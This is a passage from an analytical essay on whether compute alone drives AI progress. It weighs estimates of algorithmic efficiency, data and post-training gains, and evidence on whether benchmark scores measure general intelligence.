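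The highest figure, 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The paper fits a trend to the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. This measures how fast developers can match existing results, which is much easier when they can copy an existing model. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. A rate that includes such models is a poor measure of how quickly methods improve at the frontier.

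### Gains that grow with scale

Ho found a 10-fold efficiency gain a year hard to reconcile with the changes in the models themselves. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two networks look fairly similar.

To find the missing gains, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the step from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates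 for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to about 76, compared with the factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023 implied by the 2024 study's figures.

The experiments were tiny, however, and the answer changed when Gundlach and colleagues varied the scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters on the same web text and fitted a power law to the reducible loss of each. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. (Both are flatter than the 0.178 implied by the repaired Chinchilla formula. Exponents depend on the text and the tokenizer, so the comparison between the two networks means more than either number.) If *C*_T is the compute a Transformer needs for some loss and *C*_L is what an LSTM needs for the same loss, then

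$$\frac{C_L}{C_T}\;\propto\;C_T^{\,0.093/0.067-1}\approx C_T^{\,0.39}$$

Every tenfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM about 2.4 times larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the Transformer at around 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much at around 3 × 10^16. A Transformer without its post-2017 refinements had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so those refinements shift the curve without changing its slope much.

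Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the typical compute of a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360 times. This is the product of a factor of 352 from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer, 3.7 from switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's split between model size and data, and 2.6 from everything else. The first two, whose value grows with scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The gain averages about 2.1 times a year, which would put compute's share in the two-year example at 65%.

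A factor of 3,360 still falls short of 22,000, and it depends on a very long extrapolation. The final experiments ran for three days on eight chips, and the 2023 figure assumes roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the largest of them used. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, with the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. The 3.7 is also approximate, because Gundlach and colleagues used the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues had corrected. And nobody has tuned LSTMs at scale the way the industry has tuned Transformers. These problems cast more doubt on the exact numbers than on the general pattern.

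### Compute or ideas?

When a method's value grows with compute, there is no unique way to divide the credit for progress between the method and the compute. Suppose researchers stopped inventing new methods and only built larger Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at the historical growth in compute, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM would still rise by about 63% a year. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, it would not rise at all. The same improvement therefore counts as algorithmic progress or as compute, depending on the baseline.

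*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, quantifies the difference using an earlier version of Gundlach's results. In those results, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for models whose compute grew with the frontier, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the Transformer. Scale may matter even more than this, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 2 at every scale, while two other studies estimated factors of 7 and 20 and found that the improvement grows with compute.

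Some researchers expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems greatly accelerate progress by improving their own methods, with little new hardware. If past efficiency gains depended on increasing compute, they are a poor guide to what better methods could achieve without it. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts this objection but thinks it is minor, because companies probably compare their methods with those of a year earlier rather than with an LSTM, an older type of neural network.

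Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the company records a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should run the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the gain from ideas alone is 2.5-fold. The example seems reasonable given Gundlach's exponents, because tripling the compute would inflate a one-year measurement by only about half, even if the new method depended on scale as strongly as the Transformer does.

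But scale dependence remains under the shorter baseline, which counts the growing advantage of older inventions as part of compute's contribution. That convention is sensible for Davidson's question, and it makes compute's historical share look larger than the 2024 estimate did. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle the matter, since only they can run both this year's and last year's methods at full scale.

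The claim that compute alone drives progress, read strictly, fits the years before GPT-2 poorly, because a laboratory that had kept enlarging LSTMs would have fallen further behind with every tenfold increase in compute. The evidence from GPT-2 onwards supports the claim better. The Transformer already existed, later refinements barely changed the rate at which its performance improved with compute, and most of the gains from using it came from adding compute.

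### Better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better training text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues this from experience rather than detailed evidence. Patel and Han (2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text ranged from the Reddit-linked pages of GPT-2's era to a heavily filtered web crawl. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

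Better data improved efficiency as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and better recipes as much as multiplying it by 3.7. Moving from the 2019 data and recipe to those of 2025 improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold, so they overlapped a good deal. At 1.57 times a year, compute would account for 75% of the progress in the two-year example.

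These models are small, and Patel and Han give good reasons not to assume that the result holds for large ones. A small network has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can absorb almost any text, and filtering too hard leaves it with too little training data. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm once compute was plentiful. Patel and Han also think that the main value of better training recipes is that they keep enormous runs from breaking down. Experiments with 10^19 FLOP can't show this benefit, because runs that small wouldn't have broken down anyway.

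Whether this counts against the strict reading depends on what "matching data" means. If it means more text of the same kind, better filtering is a change of method, and a large part of the progress since 2019 doesn't support the strict reading. A supporter could reply that a big enough model wouldn't need the filtering. That may be right, but no public experiment has tested it at the scale of frontier models.

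### GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5

Statistical estimates like these depend on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Three models released within six months of each other in 2025 allow a more direct comparison, because their ability did not consistently increase with compute.

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a test of more pretraining alone, since OpenAI did not turn it into a reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that it used 19 times as much compute as GPT-4, and the publication Transformer says it was widely seen as disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

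A model can disappoint users and still score as well as its pretraining compute predicts. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, using Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which came out over eight months and so shared much the same methods. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the resulting line, assuming it had 10 times GPT-4's pretraining compute. If the true figure is nearer 19, the line would predict somewhat higher scores, so the result is less favorable than it looks. Still, more pretraining continued to improve models, although a large increase in compute produced only a modest gain.

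Grok 4 used even more compute than GPT-4.5, but according to Transformer it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". By xAI's own chart, reinforcement learning accounted for about half of Grok 4's compute, so this was not a test of pretraining alone.

GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to Ho's article (the estimates in Epoch's database put it nearer an eighth). A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year, which Ho mentions as an absurdity. The difference in compute shows that two companies can have very different methods at the same time, which is Whitfill's objection to the 2024 estimate.

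According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's training run was smaller partly because new reasoning techniques made it possible to get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new kind of post-training could match a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to GPT-4.5, but larger models are slower and more expensive to experiment on, suitable training tasks were scarce, and rivals were winning customers. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You estimated that it had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of them for three months.

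The strict reading holds that more pretraining would be enough, whatever it costs, so GPT-4.5 does not refute it. GPT-5 is evidence against using training compute to measure progress. But it is largely consistent with the loose reading, because OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025 while the final training run shrank. Grok 4 is harder to reconcile with the loose reading, because compute in more than one form and ordinary access to published methods brought it close to the leading models but not ahead of them.

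### What post-training and test-time compute add

Gains from post-training are measured in different units, such as marks on a mathematics test or ratings from users. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts them into a single measure, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* has the improvement, and a model without it would need training compute *C′* to perform as well, the gain is *C′*/*C*. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was at least 20.

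| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests; less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
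| Step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| A harness that runs the model as an agent | Over 10 on the HumanEval coding test | None | About 80 times |

Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. The survey took its results from other people's papers, so the individual figures are rough, and many are lower bounds. Multiplying them together wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the techniques' combined effect. The larger caveat is that most of the gains are narrow. InstructGPT's measured gain was equivalent to a 3,900-fold increase in training compute, but its training brought no improvement on many language tests, whereas extra pretraining tends to help with nearly everything.

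Reasoning models are trained to work through problems step by step, which earlier models could be prompted to do. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models improved about as much on GPQA and on MATH, a set of competition problems, as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this improvement as being as large as the one from the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Ord pointed out that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use.

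None of these techniques supports the strict reading, since each is a new method. Their support for the loose reading varies. Choosing among 100 solutions is plainly "more compute in some form". But Toolformer's gain used a thousandth of its training compute and no extra compute per answer, so crediting it to hardware seems perverse.

But many of these techniques are useless on a weak model. Step-by-step prompting generally helps larger models more, and Forethought points out that reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Small models trained with reinforcement learning also stop improving much earlier. Ho suspects that trying it on GPT-2 would have been a waste of time. If so, pretraining compute made the later methods possible even where it didn't directly produce the gains. Forethought thinks these methods probably depend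 on scale, but knows of no conclusive experiment.

### Where research compute goes

Compute also helps researchers find better methods. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

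| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the spending went on trial runs, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. The shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to estimate the hourly price of a chip and how well the companies used their hardware. A single video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost. The shares also measure spending rather than computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so the final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

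Much of this experimenting has to happen at large scale. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small models and fail in large ones. The reverse can also happen, so a laboratory without much compute might discard an idea that would have worked with a thousand times more.

This is good evidence for the loose reading, in which compute and methods improve together, and it casts doubt on the claim that compute alone is enough. A company that believed its current methods needed only more compute would have little reason to spend nine dollars on research for every dollar it spent on the final run. But researchers could not have made the same improvements without chips to run experiments on. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the gains came from the researchers and how much from the compute they used.

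### Larger pretraining runs in 2026

Epoch AI had expected the retreat from large training runs to be short, because post-training would soon take up so much of the budget that it could no longer be expanded cheaply. Chips were also becoming less scarce. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center* that Microsoft's new Atlanta site could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month.

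GPT-6 Astra fits the prediction. OpenAI used its 100,000 or more chips for the pretraining itself, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026). At the launch briefing, OpenAI's Aidan Clark said that on the tests OpenAI monitors during pretraining, Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by more than Sol had improved on the model before it (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Those tests come before most of the reinforcement learning, so this is evidence that the base model itself improved, though it comes from the company selling the model.

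OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and does not rank them. The extra compute did not put Astra ahead at everything. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, it scored 166 in September, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol, but on software engineering it trailed Fable by 164 to 167. Without a compute figure for Fable, we can't tell whether Anthropic achieved Fable's scores with better methods or an equally large training run.

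Astra is a clear return to scale compared with GPT-5, but much less so compared with GPT-4.5. Epoch's estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for Astra covers all of its training. If reinforcement learning took half, as it apparently did for Grok 4, about 4.7 × 10^26 went into pretraining, which is nearly eight times GPT-5's entire total but hardly more than GPT-4.5's. Pretraining compute could then explain very little of Astra's improvement over GPT-4.5, and on the strict reading most of the credit would have to go to data, recipes and reinforcement learning. Even if pretraining took nearly all of the compute, the increase over GPT-4.5 would be only a little more than twofold. The loose reading is consistent with either split, since Astra used both more compute overall and better methods.

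## Whether benchmark scores measure general ability

Training compute helped raise benchmark scores, but the case for general intelligence also depends on what the scores measure. Critics doubt that they measure general ability for four reasons: models may have seen the questions, a point on a test does not represent a fixed amount of ability, enough practice can produce skill without intelligence, and models learn much more slowly than people. The main evidence that the scores do measure general ability is that scores on very different tests rise together.

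### Contamination and teaching to the test

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions, usually by looking for long strings of text that appear in both. Only someone with the training data can do this, and the search misses paraphrased or translated questions. Outsiders can instead measure how much probability a model gives to the exact wording of a question, since text it has already seen is unusually easy to predict. They can also rephrase the questions or use similar new ones, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend to guard against companies that "juice" their scores.

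In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether models had memorised answers to GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. People wrote 1,205 new questions to match the style and difficulty of the originals. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports that some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions. Models that gave the original questions a higher probability tended to lose more, as one would expect if they had memorised them. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing, so memorised answers explain only a small part of their high scores.

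A harsher test used planning puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. Larger models did better on them, but when researchers disguised the puzzles by replacing the ordinary words, even the largest models' scores fell to almost nothing, according to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*. The larger models may have done better on the plain puzzles because they had seen more examples. But the disguises were severe. In one version an object could "feast" another, and a second used random strings that a person could barely follow. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, later did much better on both the plain and the disguised puzzles. Because that improvement came with a new kind of training and longer thinking, it gives little support to the claim that more computing power is enough, if "alone" is read strictly.

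Teaching to the test is harder to detect than memorisation, because a model trained on thousands of similar problems, without the test questions themselves, will also do well on new questions of the same kind. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this has become more common as more money depends on the scores. They cite a 2025 study of medical benchmarks by Gu and colleagues, in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes. A model that can answer without the information a question depends on must be using something else, such as hints in the wording.

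Contamination can't explain the new mathematical proofs of 2026, because nobody had solved those problems before, so the answers weren't in the training data. Training on similar problems could still have helped a lot.

### What one point is worth

Even an uncontaminated score is hard to interpret. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 problems that are hard for most people. A model that solves 150 of them is not halfway to automating mathematics. If the next model scores 20 percentage points higher, it has solved 60 more problems. It may be better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that all 60 required, and the score would be the same either way.

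How much a score rises also depends on which problems the designers included. Suppose one model solves 30 of a benchmark's 300 problems and its successor solves 90, raising the score from 10% to 30%. If the designers had added 300 easy problems that both models could solve, the same two models would have scored 55% and 65%, a gain of 10 percentage points instead of 20.

Lizka accepts that scores can rank models roughly, but even a rough ranking can fail. One model might solve 60% of the ordinary FrontierMath problems and 5% of the extra-hard set, while another solves 40% and 20%, and it wouldn't be obvious which is better at mathematics. Lizka says two of Google's Gemini 3 models seemed to differ in about this way.

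This matters for the argument about compute because both sides draw conclusions from the shape of the curve of scores against compute. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* lists returns to scale among the questions that require a measure with equal intervals, like the degrees on a thermometer. MMLU scores rose by about 23 points for every tenfold increase in compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but that figure doesn't measure how much ability each increase added. Nor can a critic infer from a score flattening near its maximum that ability is levelling off.

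Lizka has more confidence in measures with natural units, such as the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can usually complete, measured by how long they take people. But hours of work aren't necessarily units of ability either. The essay on y-axes points out that if they were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress in AI. This happens whenever a horizon more than doubles. A rise from 5 hours to 12, for example, adds 7 hours, more than all the progress from zero to 5.

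The units problem makes claims about the speed of progress and the distance left to AGI unreliable. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that models have improved at all, since a model that beats another on many tests is probably better at most of what those tests measure.

### Skill and intelligence

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes a deeper objection, which would apply even to a clean test with perfect units. A test score measures skill at a task, which can come from knowledge the designers built in, experience during training, or the system's own ability to learn. Unless the tester controls for built-in knowledge and training experience, a high score is weak evidence of the ability to learn. A developer who can add unlimited training examples can keep raising the system's skill at the task without making it any better at learning something new.

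In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the extreme example of a table that lists the right response to every possible question. A large enough table could pass any test conducted through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin accepts that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but considers its size irrelevant because he uses the example only to show that good answers don't prove intelligence.

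A language model has far less storage than a lookup table of answers would need, so it has to find patterns that cover many questions at once, as Branwen argued about addition. GPT-3 also picked up some skills that nobody had deliberately trained it for. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* describes how surprising it was that a model trained mainly on English text could translate between languages.

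This reply shows that language models generalise to some extent, but not how far. Chollet's argument applies most strongly to skills that developers train for directly, and reinforcement learning has made such training much more common since 2019. A developer might respond by training on nearly everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* quotes the technologist Steve Newman, who asks how far a company can get by "simply putting an insane number of things in distribution [in the training data]". If that worked for most human jobs, the resulting system could meet OpenAI's economic definition of AGI but still fail Chollet's, because it would need more training for every new job.

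### Learning speed

In November 2025, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to put a number on the difference between human and machine learning. Its example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. After learning to imitate human games, AlphaStar played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. For a human professional, the essay deliberately overestimates the practice needed, assuming 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35:

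$$35\times\frac{16}{24}\approx 23\ \text{years}\qquad\qquad \frac{60{,}000}{23}\approx 2{,}600$$

On this estimate, people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar, and they also keep learning. According to the essay, some top players conjectured that AlphaStar's results stopped improving because opponents who played it repeatedly worked out how to beat it, while AlphaStar no longer changed.

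AlphaStar is an imperfect comparison for a language model because it trained on a single game. A language model starts a new task with knowledge from pretraining, much as people start StarCraft with years of experience of the world. But even if a model can then learn some tasks from a few examples, it needs far more experience than a person to acquire its general knowledge. Someone who takes in 30,000 words a day encounters about 220 million in 20 years, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much text.

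The essay gives five reasons why scaling can't make up for this inefficiency, and events have refuted one of them. It claimed that no language model had produced a single correct and new idea in any academic field, and that a million times more data and compute probably wouldn't change this. By July 2026, an AI had disproved Paul Erdős's famous conjecture about distances between points. In September, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that an internal model generated the proposed proof and that OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it.

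The premise about adapting to change with little data is now only half right. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that it can learn unfamiliar games quickly within a session, but it doesn't keep what it has learned for the next session. Carrying over knowledge in this way was an important part of the essay's comparison with human players.

The shortage of data for many skills remains a good argument. Psychotherapists rarely record their sessions, business deals are negotiated in private, and some factory tools appear in hardly any videos. Companies can build practice environments for particular industries, but if models need thousands of times as much practice as people, each environment has to provide that much. The essay also says that models can't learn from video the way they learn from text, and that this is an unsolved research problem rather than a lack of compute. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld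 2.0, a test of operating a computer, doesn't refute this, because operating a computer is different from learning a trade by watching people do it.

The remaining premise comes from Ord, who calculated that another increase in reinforcement learning as large as the one companies had already made would take five times the world's annual electricity generation. The calculation may be right, but it assumes that training methods stay the same. Better methods can improve a model's performance with the same amount of compute, and leading models have continued to improve since Ord's essay appeared. His calculation is therefore a better argument against reaching AGI by adding compute to unchanged methods than against reaching AGI at all.

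### Scores that rise together

A model's score on one benchmark is a good guide to its score on another, which would not be true if benchmarks measured only skills that were trained separately. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, using a correlation that is 1 when two tests rank the models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

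Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain such a pattern. With a single factor, the formula is

$$x_{mb}\approx \mu_b+\lambda_b\,g_m$$

where *x* is the score of model *m* on test *b*, *μ* is the average score on that test, *g* is the model's level on the common factor, and *λ* is how strongly the test depends on that factor. The software chooses the values of *g* and *λ* that leave as little of the variation in scores unexplained as possible. If 17 tests all had a correlation of 0.73 with one another, a single factor could account for

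$$\frac{1+16\times 0.73}{17}\approx 75\%$$

of the variation. The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same kind of pattern in people in 1904. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and Spearman called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence.

Studies of language models consistently find a large first factor but differ on how many others there are. Ruan and colleagues found that the first factor captured nearly 80% of the variation among base models. They cite Ilić, who found that one factor explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards, and Burnell and colleagues, who needed three factors to explain 82% of the variation on HELM, another collection of tests. Epoch AI applied principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and found that the first component captured only about half of the variation.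 The *ADELE technical blog* says these disagreements arise mainly because the models under test keep changing and the sets of benchmarks are too narrow to represent the whole range of mental tasks.

A more basic problem with treating the first factor as intelligence is that it may largely reflect when a model was released. Suppose a researcher measured height, vocabulary and running speed in children from age 2 to 16. All three would rise together, and factor analysis would find one large common factor, which would mostly be age. Similarly, newer language models usually have more compute, better data and better post-training, so they do better at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data, which on one test includes models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

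*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that take separate work to develop, but companies develop them all because customers want them all. Compute would be far more powerful in the deep world. In the contingent world, a company would have to fund each improvement, and those improvements might help little with a task it had not prepared for.

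Epoch finds a little evidence for the contingent world in its second component, nicknamed "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 did unusually well on tests of agents, but worse on vision and advanced mathematics than their general level would predict. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. However, the component was only borderline statistically significant, and it doesn't rule out some generalisation between tasks.

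The base models that Ruan and colleagues studied offer better evidence that a general ability underlies benchmark scores. Training to predict text had alone improved their scores on general knowledge, common sense and mathematics together, and within each model family the common factor rose steadily with compute. These models had not had the post-training that companies now use to improve performance on particular tasks. Such targeted training may have made abilities more separate, which would explain the smaller common factor in Epoch's later data, but the two studies used different benchmarks, so comparing them can't establish this.

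A good test would be a benchmark for a task that no developer had prepared for. If scores on it followed the common factor, that would strongly support the deep explanation. But Epoch points out that outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the common factor to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which already appeared in the comparison of Astra with its rivals. The index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Since no model has taken every test, Epoch estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, using the formula

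$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When *α* is 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%, so the two are three units apart. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they share no test, as long as other models link their tests.

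Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, compared with 169 for Astra. Epoch had just changed its statistical method to give the probability that one model is better than another. For example, Epoch gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

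The index solves the problem of saturated benchmarks but not the problem of units. Its zero point and the size of its units are conventions. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Epoch originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later changed the scale so that the same model scored 150, which is as harmless as changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The S-shaped curve in the formula is a more serious problem, because it determines how many units a rise from 27% to 88% corresponds to. Other curves can fit the data about as well and give different distances between models. This may not change the overall picture much, because the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

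That close match is only partly reassuring. A ranking depends on how often companies release models. If a company split one improvement into 100 small releases, the top model's rank would rise by 100 places instead of one. Benchmarks also depend on the models, since designers choose questions that distinguish between current ones. The index has improved faster since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and METR's time horizons have also accelerated. The essay on y-axes suggests that a shared change in how people build tests might explain both accelerations, but it doesn't show that such a change happened.

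We can't use a single number to distinguish the deep world from the contingent one either, because the index is built on the assumption of a single scale. An ability that every model lacks also can't contribute to a common factor, since factor analysis uses only differences between models. All the models could therefore share a serious gap even when the first factor is large.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a human scale

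Hendrycks and colleagues designed their battery of ten human abilities to expose such gaps. Each ability is worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
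| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled in two and a half years, which is evidence of progress across several kinds of ability, including reasoning on problems that a person can't solve from habit alone. But 10 of the 30 new points came from vision and hearing, where the version of GPT-4 in the comparison had scored zero. Three abilities didn't improve, including memory storage and retrieval. Memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience, stayed at zero, and retrieval stayed at 4 because both models invented facts when recalling knowledge.

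The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of compute alone, because GPT-5's training compute was only about three times GPT-4's and OpenAI had also changed many other things, including the kinds of input the model could handle.

The units problem applies here too. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted every ability equally to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counted for half of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32%. The battery also describes tasks instead of listing fixed questions, and anyone can test a model on those tasks and grade the answers themselves. This makes it harder for companies to train on the exact questions, but two careful graders could reach different totals.

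### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI already has general intelligence. They use the informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. People judge one another's intelligence by conversation and behaviour, and Chen and colleagues think machines should be judged the same way.

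They sort the evidence into three tiers, as Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next expert performance in several fields, and the highest revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judge that leading models have met the first two, and that the third would be an unfair requirement for general intelligence because hardly any people meet it.

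One piece of evidence for the lowest tier is a Turing test, in which judges exchange text with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, well above the rate for the real participants. The result shows how well the model can imitate a person, but a test in which judges take a machine for human more often than they do real people is a doubtful measure of intelligence. The evidence for the expert tier is better, though it relies on the kind of exam results that the four objections address.

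Chen and colleagues also reply to the argument about learning speed. In a passage quoted by a Daily Nous reader, they say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true of their chess, but it doesn't answer Chollet, who would want to know how long each of them would take to learn a new game.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* within weeks, and published the longer *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* online. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with performance on tests. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Researchers once trained pigeons to pick out photographs containing people, and the birds could do this even with photographs they had never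 seen. Their success doesn't show that they could reason about people.

Their best example compares how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave firm answers. This example is more useful than a general appeal to hidden processes because the difference shows up in behaviour, and a test that marked only the final verdict would miss it.

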